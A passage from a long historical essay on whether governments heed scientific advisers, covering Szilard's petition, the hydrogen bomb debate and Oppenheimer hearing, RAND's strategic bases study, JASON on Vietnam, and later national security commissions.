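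Many people at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, also signed the petition before military authorities stopped it circulating. The authorities said it was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. The physicist Edward Teller planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that it was improper for scientists to apply that kind of political pressure.

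General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels, which he controlled. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

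Groves also looked for ways to punish Szilard. On 4 July, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, he wrote to Churchill's adviser Lindemann, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford, to ask about Lindemann's meeting with Szilard. He found nothing he could use. The other signers of Szilard's petition were more vulnerable, and few kept working on weapons after the war, though some left because they objected to the work. Two undated lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and note when each left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, though the lists alone don't prove it.

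The petition probably wouldn't have changed much even if Truman had read it. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) summarises the dispute among historians over how far Truman made a decision at all. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one not to override existing plans. If Bernstein and Norris are right, Szilard was asking a new president to halt a programme that was close to completion and that the government believed would end the war sooner.

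### From the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to the Baruch Plan

After the war the government asked for advice on international control, the subject that Bohr and Franck had raised. In January 1946 Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them and supplied many of their ideas.

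Franck's committee had suggested either rationing uranium ore between countries or tracking every pound mined. Lilienthal's group thought such inspection would fail if countries kept running their own plants. The same mines, separation plants and reactors can be used for either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions, and every government would have a reason to get ahead of its rivals. The group therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every dangerous stage, from mining onward. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

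Under this plan, any national attempt to mine uranium or build a separation plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the other countries would have plants of their own and time to respond. The United States would keep its bombs while the system was being set up and give them up at a later stage.

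Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations. The choice dismayed Lilienthal, and Oppenheimer declined to serve as Baruch's scientific adviser. Baruch kept the international authority but insisted on swift punishment for violators, and on removing the great powers' right to veto it. Acheson objected that this added nothing, since punishing a great power would mean war regardless of any treaty. The Soviet Union, which was regularly outvoted at the United Nations, saw the veto as its main protection there.

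Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing its order, so that countries would ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

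Baruch's changes made the proposal easier to refuse, but they probably did not decide the outcome. Stalin had put his own bomb project on an emergency footing in August 1945, and the consultants' version would also have left him without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs for a time. American leaders were under little pressure to compromise. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts thought the Soviet Union might need four or five years to build a bomb, but Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, thought it could take as long as twenty.

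### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. The test came at a bad time for Washington. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the blockade of Berlin and the Communist capture of Peking among the events of the preceding eighteen months. Truman announced the test on 23 September, and within weeks officials were looking for a way to regain the lead.

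Many of them favoured building the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, an idea Teller had been working on since 1942. In October Lawrence came to Washington to press for it, and Lewis Strauss, a financier on the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his fellow commissioners to take it up. The commission was the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project. It put the question to its standing advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired.

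Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the country's most senior military officer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) then recommended studies of how to produce more material for ordinary atomic bombs, more work on battlefield bombs, and a new project to produce neutrons, partly for "boosters", which use a small amount of fusion to improve a fission bomb. It was not recommending disarmament, and some of its advice was welcome, since Truman had approved a large expansion of bomb production earlier that month.

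No member of the committee would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. In the Super, a bomb of this kind would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. The design would almost certainly also need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors. The committee said that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. It still put the chance of success within five years at better than even, which is evidence against the later accusation that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the difficulties.

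Six members signed a majority annex, which says that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The figures follow from the way blast spreads. The radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, so

area ∝ E^(2/3), where E is the energy released.

A bomb with 100 times the energy damages about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy damages 100 times the area. The largest bomb would therefore do as much damage as 100 ordinary bombs dropped in different places. It would save money only if it cost less than they did, and the committee could not tell whether it would.

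The majority's main objection was moral and political. There was no limit to how large such a bomb could be, because a builder could always add more deuterium, which was cheap. Using one would mean choosing to kill a vast number of civilians, and it "might become a weapon of genocide." Oppenheimer, Conant and the other four wrote that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from trying to build one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, retaliating with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective to using a Super.

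Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", stronger language than the majority used, but proposed a weaker commitment. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and the committee's main report explains that some members wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet answer. Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test.

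The commissioners divided three to two against going ahead immediately with the hydrogen bomb, with Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission, in the majority. Their report to Truman (reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*) said that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission," though they normally decided such matters themselves after consulting the Defense Department. In November Strauss wrote to Truman in favour of the bomb, and in January the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised him that renouncing it would be foolhardy. Acheson, now Secretary of State, had backed international control in 1946, but he told an aide that he could not see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

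Truman made the decision on 31 January 1950, in a meeting with Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense that by the usual account lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. That day he announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. His order at this stage was to find out whether the bomb was feasible, which fell short of the all-out programme its supporters wanted. Within days the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union, and in March Truman approved preparations for production.

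This is a difficult case for the idea that decision-makers accept advice when they feel they are in trouble. Truman's government recognised that it had lost its atomic monopoly and had no ready answer, and the commission asked its advisory committee for help. The committee replied with a careful report, and Truman overruled it. Feeling in trouble made officials more receptive to people who offered them a weapon, but the committee was asking them to give up what looked like a solution. Its alternative was a larger supply of ordinary atomic bombs, which the government was already building.

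York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later judged the committee's advice basically correct. Its forecasts were mixed. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, well within the five years, but only after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a new design in 1951. The majority had doubted that the Soviet Union would have such a weapon within a decade, but the Soviets tested one in 1955. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* notes that Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after the 1951 breakthrough, largely because he thought a Soviet bomb was now inevitable.

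### The hearing of 1954

In 1953 Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. That November William Borden, until recently the chief staff member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December. Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, but the last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

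A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, used the 1949 report in cross-examination. According to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb then confronted him with the majority's statement that a super bomb "should never be produced," and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Glenn Seaborg, a member who had signed the Franck Report, missed the meeting but had written to Oppenheimer beforehand, with reluctance, that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

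Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program disturbing. The commission upheld the decision four to one in June.

It is hard to say how far the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer was punishment for his advice. He had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviets, and he admitted this at the hearing. The commissioners said they were relying on his associations and defects of character, not his opinions about the bomb. But officials had known about most of these matters when they cleared him in 1947. In 2022 the US Energy Secretary annulled the decision, citing a flawed process. Whatever the commissioners' motives, other advisers could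 see that a lawyer might use their confidential advice as evidence against them.

### Did the scientists fail because they were not in charge?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, analysts who studied the scientists' attempts to influence nuclear policy, conclude that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Bohr and Szilard failed even though they had prestige, reasoned well, could reach powerful people and understood the weapon better than almost anyone in government. Outsiders who understand how government works have a better chance, but they still depend on the judgment of those in power, which can be capricious.

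In his Palladium essay, Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush, an engineer turned research administrator. In 1940 Bush wanted a new agency for weapons research. He won over people in the military and Congress, as well as Roosevelt's closest aide, Harry Hopkins, and then got the president's approval in less than ten minutes. Once in charge, Bush shut out anyone who approached him the way he had approached Roosevelt. When Lawrence pressed him in 1941 to speed up work on fission, Bush told him to use the internal procedure or be "utterly on the outside." Bush went to Roosevelt about a bomb only after the British officially sent him a report saying one was feasible.

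But the British scientists had no power in Washington either, and their report helped to start the Manhattan Project. Teller and Lawrence could not order the government to build a hydrogen bomb in 1949, and they had less formal standing on the question than Oppenheimer's committee. In both cases the outsiders who wanted to build a weapon got their way, which suggests that what scientists asked for mattered more than their lack of power. Bohr, Franck and Szilard wanted a government to hold back in a race or trust a rival, which is about the hardest thing to ask of one. Teller's success may not show much influence, though, since Strauss and the Joint Chiefs had their own reasons for wanting the bomb.

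Another objection is that the scientists misjudged the institutions they were dealing with. This fits Szilard, who asked Byrnes for restraint and for a share in policymaking at the same meeting, and later entrusted his petition to a chain of command that ended with Groves. The General Advisory Committee, however, was answering a question the commission had put to it, listened to the military and had the support of three of the five commissioners. Its members may still have misread Truman's political position, because their report gave him little to tell the public if the Soviet Union built the weapon first.

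The word "reliably" also makes Burja and Lerangis's claim hard to test. Lilienthal chaired the responsible agency, attended the meeting on 31 January 1950, and lost the argument. If he doesn't count as a decision-maker, only the president does, and the claim is nearly true by definition. Even presidents inherit plans, as Norris says of Truman in 1945. The claim is also too broad to rest on a single episode. In Britain, Blackett and Williams changed what commanders did without holding command themselves, although they were helping those commanders to win.

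The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* concludes instead that scientists often do best by creating institutions that affect policy indirectly. Szilard helped found several such institutions after the war. He also had one clear success, the campaign of 1945 and 1946 against leaving atomic energy to the military. He and other scientists took their case to the press and to Congress, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists were still outsiders, but this time they were asking politicians to take power away from the army rather than give up a weapon.

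## Standing science advisers in the Cold War, 1946–1973

While the atomic scientists campaigned for civilian control of the bomb, the American military arranged to keep getting the help that civilians had given it during the war. By the end of the 1950s, the government had permanent outside advisers at several levels, from boards for individual armed services to a committee for the president. The government gave these advisers secret information and a chance to be heard, and in return most of them kept their conclusions private.

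In 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked Theodore von Kármán, an aeronautics expert at the California Institute of Technology, to collect the most advanced ideas in the field and project them into the future. Von Kármán recruited 33 academic colleagues, and their work filled 14 volumes, according to *Harnessing the Genie*, an official Air Force history (Gorn, 1988). The group recommended constant scientific inquiry and a separate agency for aeronautical research. The Air Force set up a permanent Scientific Advisory Board in 1947 and a research and development command in 1950.

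Arnold also helped to found Project RAND, which began in 1946 inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became a separate corporation in 1948. According to *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), an anniversary history by RAND's staff, RAND could advise on nearly everything the Air Force did, had ready access to decision-makers, and chose its own subjects as far as possible. The Air Force also used RAND to compete with the Navy. Major General Curtis LeMay, knowing that the Navy had commissioned its own satellite studies, gave RAND three weeks to report on whether satellites were feasible, and RAND delivered its report two days before the Navy's.

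The Air Force's internal analysts had much less freedom. Perry (1969), in *The Air Force and Operations Research*, wrote that the analysts at headquarters kept to matters they could easily quantify and avoided disputes over doctrine, while other offices inside the service often had to produce evidence against outside studies. He explained that a headquarters analyst who questioned strategy would have been pressing his own chief to consider things the chief would instinctively reject. This is plausible, though Perry worked at RAND and had reason to think well of outsiders. He also passed on a friend's remark that operational research had its most striking successes in the Royal Air Force while Britain was losing the war, because commanders desperate for radical measures would listen to radical criticism.

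### The strategic bases study

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. The first jet bombers could not reach many of their Soviet targets from the United States, and bombers stationed overseas could also attack more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, suggested that an overseas force might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home, and noted that the Air Force gave such considerations great weight.

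The Air Force expected RAND to recommend the set of bases that would get the most out of its bombers. Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch the bombers before a Soviet attack arrived. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, and his team instead asked how the bombers could survive a Soviet first strike and then retaliate.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared the distances from each possible base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which the Soviet Union could attack it. The study examined how these distances together affected the cost of extending the bombers' range, the cost of supplying them, and the number of bombers lost to enemy fighters or on the ground. A base near the Soviet Union shortens the flight to the target, but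 Soviet bombers can also reach the base sooner.

A simplified calculation shows why losses on the ground mattered so much. If an overseas force can fly 2.5 times as many strikes as a home force of the same size, it keeps its advantage after a surprise attack only if

2.5 × s₁ > s₂, where s₁ is the share of bombers that survives overseas and s₂ the share that survives at home.

If 80 per cent of the bombers at home survive, at least 32 per cent of those overseas must survive. The team concluded that the overseas bases were the weakest point in the force. It recommended basing the bombers farther back or in the United States, relying more on long-range aircraft and aerial tankers, and either abandoning many overseas bases or strengthening them against atomic attack.

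General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND in 1952 to speed the study up. The team finished it in 1953 and briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. That September an Air Staff committee reported its own analysis of the study. According to RAND's anniversary history, many officers disliked the proposals, and the researchers put opponents off by pressing their case aggressively.

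Three years later, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) found the bombers still vulnerable, including those in the United States. It said that the Air Force planned to address most of the weaknesses, but none of them adequately. The bombers were crowded onto a few poorly defended bases, the radar network had large gaps, and crews responded too slowly to get away. RAND recommended some fifty measures, at a cost of about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. Buying more bombers would not help much. If an attack destroys 95 per cent of a force of 1,000, 50 survive, and doubling the force on the same bases saves only another 50.

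The same report suggests why officers had not been very alarmed. In their war games, a Soviet attack devastated the United States, but American bombers still got away and devastated the Soviet Union. The organisers had fixed the amount of warning in advance and often sent the imaginary attackers straight into American defences instead of around them. Officers thought the results confirmed that their plans would deter an attack. Like Harris, the Air Force had no easy way to check its assumptions, since nobody had attacked its bases.

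### How much the study changed

According to RAND's anniversary history, the Air Force resisted Wohlstetter's recommendations at the time but heeded them in 1960, when his colleague Harry Rowen argued for moving the new Atlas missile from an above-ground launcher to an underground silo. If that is right, adoption took about seven years, and the Air Force adopted the underlying principle of protecting a force so that it can strike back. The original study dealt only with the 1950s, before missiles were a serious threat. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had already concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for that decade would be entirely ineffective against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

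The study's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Longer-range bombers would have reduced the need for overseas bases in any case. RAND also listed several other studies that had found the bombers vulnerable, including one by the Air Force's own operations analysts. The Air Force might therefore have reached the same view without Wohlstetter. Most of the claims for the study's influence come from RAND, which taught it as a case history in a course for decision-makers. The course lectures appeared in 1964 and again as *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade, 2000).

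The argument about overseas bases continued. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* replied to Major General Dale O. Smith, who still defended them in December 1959. Smith pointed out that an attacker who destroyed missile bases abroad first would give the United States extra warning, while one who did not would have to time his missiles to hit targets abroad and in the United States at once. He had a reasonable point that an exposed base could complicate an attack, whereas Wohlstetter's analysis treated it mainly as a liability.

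### A committee in the White House

President Truman set up a science advisory committee in 1951, but it sat outside the White House. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower brought the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. He also appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser. David Beckler, who served on the committee's staff, writes in *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising* (2005) that the committee was most effective under Eisenhower and Kennedy, when the first three science advisers had strong access to the president.

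That access let a president check what his departments told him. Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and experts from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission predicted disaster whenever agreement looked likely. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* says the committee helped both presidents stand up to these predictions. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance.

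Scientists could estimate the probability of detecting a secret underground test, but Beckler thought a president should not ask them how high that probability had to be, because the answer depends on how much risk the country is willing to take. Weapons experts who opposed the committee were also making a political judgment when they said that a treaty was too dangerous.

The committee gave both presidents technical grounds for pursuing a test ban over their own officials' objections. It probably did not persuade either of them to want one, since presidents tended to choose advisers who already shared their views. As in the pesticides case, an outside committee was useful to a president who could not rely on his own departments, even if it only confirmed what he already suspected.

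Less convenient advice often stayed secret. A separate panel, the Gaither committee, reported to Eisenhower on military preparedness in 1957. Its members wanted to publish a version without the military secrets, but when Senator Lyndon Johnson asked for the report, Eisenhower refused. He explained that advisers give their views in confidence. *Toward an Open Advisory System* suggests a more likely motive, that presidents did not want to give their critics ammunition.

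### JASON and the bombing of North Vietnam

JASON was a group of academic scientists, mostly physicists, who spent their summers on secret studies for the Defense Department. They worked through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation. In the summer of 1966 they studied the American bombing of North Vietnam, which was meant to stop the North from supplying the war in the South. In their report, dated 29 August, they argued that the bombing was ineffective, without making a moral case against it.

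The generals largely ignored the report. But Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, attached its conclusions to a 14 October memorandum advising President Johnson against increasing the bombing. Johnson was not persuaded, and McNamara later left the Pentagon. A second JASON study, in December 1967, again found that the bombing was achieving little.

The scientists had more success when they proposed an alternative to bombing. They suggested a barrier along the northern edge of South Vietnam, with electronic sensors to detect men and supplies moving south, and claimed that it would cut off support for the fighters in the South more effectively than bombing did. The government built part of the barrier, which the press called the McNamara Line. It grew into a much larger system of electronic warfare, but the government used it in addition to the bombing that the advisers had meant it to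 replace.

This result resembles the experience of the atomic scientists, who found it much easier to get a weapon built than to get one stopped. It also somewhat supports the idea that decision-makers listen when they see their usual methods failing. McNamara was looking for an alternative to more bombing, while the generals still thought more bombing was the answer. But McNamara may already have had doubts before he read the study, in which case it gave him arguments and did not change his mind.

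*The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, quotes one of the study's leaders, who was so bitter that he resigned from all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he told them. "Whatever advice you give the military will be twisted." When JASON's work on weapons for the war became known, some of its members at Columbia University received threatening telephone calls and hate mail. JASON had kept its criticism of the bombing secret, so the public heard mainly about the technology.

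### The break with Nixon

Relations between the White House and its scientists had already weakened under Johnson when the dispute over missile defence made the split public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, both government advisers, argued in *Scientific American* that trying to defend American cities with Johnson's planned system was futile. They had first made the case in a talk at a scientific meeting. Bethe said that he spent the ten days before the talk telephoning defence officials to urge them to clear his text, and that the Pentagon's research director cleared it on a Saturday.

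Nixon replaced Johnson's system with Safeguard, and officials cited scientists in support of it. Several of these scientists objected that officials had misrepresented what they had said. Former members of the president's committee then testified to Congress against Safeguard.

Nixon also supported the planned supersonic airliner. In March 1969 the *New York Times* reported that a committee he had appointed was against it, but the public took little interest until the documents themselves came out seven months later. The White House kept Garwin's separate report on the aircraft secret. When Congress invited him to testify, he did not directly contradict officials, but described the noise the aircraft would make around large cities and the setbacks in its design. Congress stopped funding the project in 1971.

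Nixon defended the secrecy by saying that reports written for a president "are supposed to be held in confidence". In late 1972 he decided to do without the committee, and it was abolished in 1973. Some observers blamed its unwelcome advice. Beckler mentions the disputes over missile defence and the airliner, but also strains over Vietnam and older problems. The National Security Council, the budget office and the heads of departments could all see the science adviser as a rival, and the generalists around a president distrusted specialists. If the committee had lost touch with the president before its members dissented in public, their dissent may have been partly a result of its lost influence as well as a cause. Nixon had also already decided on missile defence and the airliner, and he had little use for advisers who wanted to reopen those decisions.

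### Loyalty or public dissent

Primack and von Hippel thought that advisers kept silent far too often. An adviser who goes public risks losing his access and being replaced by a "yes man". He has usually spent years working his way up through the committees, his colleagues respect him for it, and he may run a laboratory that depends on government money. So he stays silent and tells himself he will be more useful later. Primack and von Hippel suspected that this was usually a mistake, because people see the difficulties of the present battle but not those of future ones, and so overestimate what they will achieve in them.

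Primack and von Hippel examined three common defences of advisers' confidentiality. The first compares the adviser to a lawyer, who keeps a client's secrets. But a lawyer helps one side against another, so the comparison treats the public and Congress as the government's opponents, and leaves the government with most of the experts. The second is that the president was elected to decide and an adviser's only duty is to inform him. Primack and von Hippel called this a theory of elected dictatorship, because citizens cannot judge a decision if they do not know the facts. The third is that a lone scientist cannot change anything. They answered that some had, although it took persistence, and that a single statement or petition usually just annoyed the officials concerned.

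They proposed two guidelines. An adviser should tell the public about government policies or practices that he believes threaten its health and welfare, and he should speak out when officials misrepresent or suppress information that a public debate needs. Of the cases they studied, they found only two in which advisers took the initiative, Garwin's evidence on the airliner and his article with Bethe. The members of the National Academy of Sciences' Food and Nutrition Board stayed silent for almost fifteen years while the Food and Drug Administration ignored their concerns about cyclamate, an artificial sweetener.

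Advisers also feared raising a false alarm. Primack and von Hippel replied that people should be able to judge for themselves whether a benefit is worth an uncertain risk. They knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded concern. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the most confident advisers were likely to speak out under the existing system, and if more did, there would presumably be more mistakes.

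Beckler took nearly the opposite view, arguing that an adviser can resign and then oppose the policy in public, but can't in good faith do so while still serving unless the decision-maker agrees. He warned that officials will stop asking for advice if they fear that their advisers will use confidential information against them. Nixon's decision to abolish his science advisory committee lends this warning some support. But resigning does little to inform the public if the relevant report remains secret, and JASON's members stayed loyal but the government still did not adopt their advice on bombing.

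Leaks sometimes achieved what loyal advisers could not. Someone leaked an advisory report written for the Environmental Protection Agency that dismissed fears about the herbicide 2,4,5-T. Independent scientists published criticism that corrected the advisers, who had been too complacent, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, rejected the report's recommendations. Primack and von Hippel thought the case unusual because qualified scientists outside government were ready to take up the issue at once.

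### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress tried to reduce the secrecy in 1972 by passing the Federal Advisory Committee Act, after two years of hearings. Besides the annual reports on how agencies respond to advice, the act requires agencies to announce committee meetings in advance and make the committees' papers available to the public, subject to exemptions. The government's daily bulletin soon listed about ten meetings a day. A lawyer who worked with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader got parts of the meetings on nuclear reactor safety opened just by threatening to sue.

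*Toward an Open Advisory System* describes how officials could still avoid this openness by closing meetings to protect national security, trade secrets or frank internal discussion. They faced no penalty for abusing these exemptions, and anyone who sued might win only after the information had lost its value. The Act also appeared not to cover the National Research Council, which organises studies for the National Academies. The Council's roughly 800 committees supplied nearly half of the executive branch's scientific advisers.

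In the lawsuit over Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner, the appeals court narrowed one of the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions. It held that officials could use the exemption to withhold facts only if these were "inextricably intertwined" with policymaking. But the national security exemption would still have covered JASON's study of the bombing, and the Act did not protect advisers who spoke out. The Act helped most on civilian questions such as drugs and reactors, where outsiders could use the released papers to check what officials said.

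### Beckler's principles for decision-makers

Beckler's essay, first published in 1991, offers thirteen principles for officials who receive advice. Beckler says they should know when to look for outside help, because officials with large staffs can wrongly feel self-sufficient, and the staff may not want to be challenged by outsiders. He says they should also be open to every source, including professional societies and public interest groups, whose unsolicited reports rarely get onto an official's agenda.

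No scientific advice is purely objective, so a panel on a policy question needs members with different backgrounds and political leanings. Their private interests should not conflict with their advice. The membership should change regularly, since long-serving advisers may become captives of the official they advise. Experts who did not work on an important report should review it critically.

Officials should expect experts to disagree. They should give unusual views a fair hearing and test them against the evidence. They should also respect the limits of scientific advice and not ask scientists to settle questions that are partly political. Some claimed that the physicists' knowledge of the hydrogen bomb gave them a right to recommend against building it, and Beckler thought this claim was dangerous. Advisers also need research staff, a relationship of trust with the decision-maker and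 regular meetings with him. Where possible, the public should be able to attend the advisers' own meetings and read their reports.

The last principle is to make advice a normal part of management, with a procedure for following it up. Beckler's model is the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. The Secretary of Defense had required a written response to the board's conclusions and recommendations. This is a kind of duty to respond, although the response goes to the board and need not be public. It at least lets the advisers find out what the department did and why.

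Most of these principles are sensible, but they assume that the official receiving the advice wants it to be good. An official who uses a panel only symbolically could follow many of them and still ignore the result. Beckler's own history also suggests that procedures mattered less than the president's interest. The committee's strength depended on its access to him, and it could do little to make a president keep listening.

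### Alic's claim about military judgment

In the talk that ASU News reported, Alic said the military began turning away from outside expertise after 1945, when the services came to rely more on professional military judgment. They trained more of their own engineers, and the Air Force Academy was built around engineering. When civilians won an argument over a weapon, service leaders expected to outwait them.

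Gorn's history gives this some support. He found that independent scientists played a steadily smaller role in the Air Force's five major technology forecasts between 1945 and 1986, as officers trained in research and development took over. The Scientific Advisory Board's advice became shorter-term and narrower. But Gorn notes that the board now had competitors, including the Defense Science Board and research organisations like RAND. Some of its lost influence therefore went to other outsiders.

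The ballistic missile is a harder case for Alic. Engineers proposed the Atlas in 1946, but the Air Force kept giving priority to cruise missiles, which fly like pilotless aircraft. Its analysts assumed that experience with bombers would make these easier to develop. By 1952 or 1953, Perry says, studies done mostly outside the regular Air Force had shown that cruise missiles would be less accurate, dependable and cost-effective than ballistic missiles. Early in 1954 RAND and a committee chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann both recommended a ballistic missile programme. RAND's history says that the Air Force started such a programme in 1955, although Perry says that it preferred cruise missiles until 1957.

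Outsiders helped to change one of the service's most important decisions, but they had senior backing. Perry says some of the missile committees existed only because senior civilian officials insisted on them. McNamara later brought the RAND analysts Charles Hitch, Alain Enthoven and Rowen into the Defense Department, where their way of judging the services' proposals sometimes strained RAND's relations with the Air Force. As officials, they could influence budgets directly, so their success is only partly evidence that outside advice works.

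Alic's claim therefore describes what the services preferred more convincingly than what they could get. It also fits some kinds of advice better than others. The Air Force acted within a few years on von Kármán's proposals, which gave it a new board and a new command, but it took more than a decade to accept the ballistic missile, because that meant admitting that the bomber might one day be unnecessary.

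## Safety panels and commissions before and after disasters, 1981–2011

Nixon abolished his standing science committee in 1973, but presidents and Congress went on appointing commissions. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, counts more than 200 since 1983. Few people in Washington expect much of them. Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to two presidents, used to joke that a president blames his predecessor in the first crisis, appoints a commission in the second and prepares to hand over to a successor in the third.

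The political scientist Jordan Tama retells the joke in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* and argues that it is mostly wrong. His study is one of the few that count how often governments follow this kind of advice.

### Tama's 51 commissions

Tama defined a commission as a temporary, purely advisory panel that Congress or the executive branch sets up, with at least two members, including a private citizen, and a deadline to report within four years. This excludes panels that standing bodies such as the Defense Science Board form for themselves. It also excludes the commissions on closing military bases, which had more than advisory power because the president and Congress had to accept or reject their proposals without revision.

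Tama writes that his book covers all 51 national security commissions that reported between January 1981, when the Reagan administration began, and the end of 2006. Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews with a reply from Tama, variously give 1961, 1981 and 1983 as the starting year. A later version of Tama's data, released for other researchers in Tama (2013), *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*, runs to January 2009.

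To measure influence, he checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. In interviews, he also asked 209 commissioners, staff members and officials to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95.

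Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, the book's statistical chapter, tested three conditions that might give a commission more influence:

- It follows a crisis, which makes the status quo unpopular and leaves politicians looking for a proposal they can agree on.
- The executive branch creates it, because presidents appoint members faster than Congress does and the members tend to disagree less along party lines.
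- It has a narrow mandate, so its members can agree more easily and fewer officials have to accept the result.

The evidence supported all three. Tama also tested whether commissions with more expertise have more influence and concluded that political credibility usually matters more. When respected members of both parties sign a unanimous report, politicians can see that a proposal is politically safe to support.

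Political pressure is hard to measure, so Tama counted a commission as a response to crisis if a disaster or government scandal had led to it. This measure does not show a sense of predicament, because a president can appoint a commission after a scandal just to quiet critics.

In February 2004, after the American search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had found none, George W. Bush appointed a commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge. It was to study the failings of the intelligence agencies but not how the White House had used their work. The commission made 74 proposals in March 2005. The *New York Times* said in an editorial that it could have saved time and paper by not publishing them.

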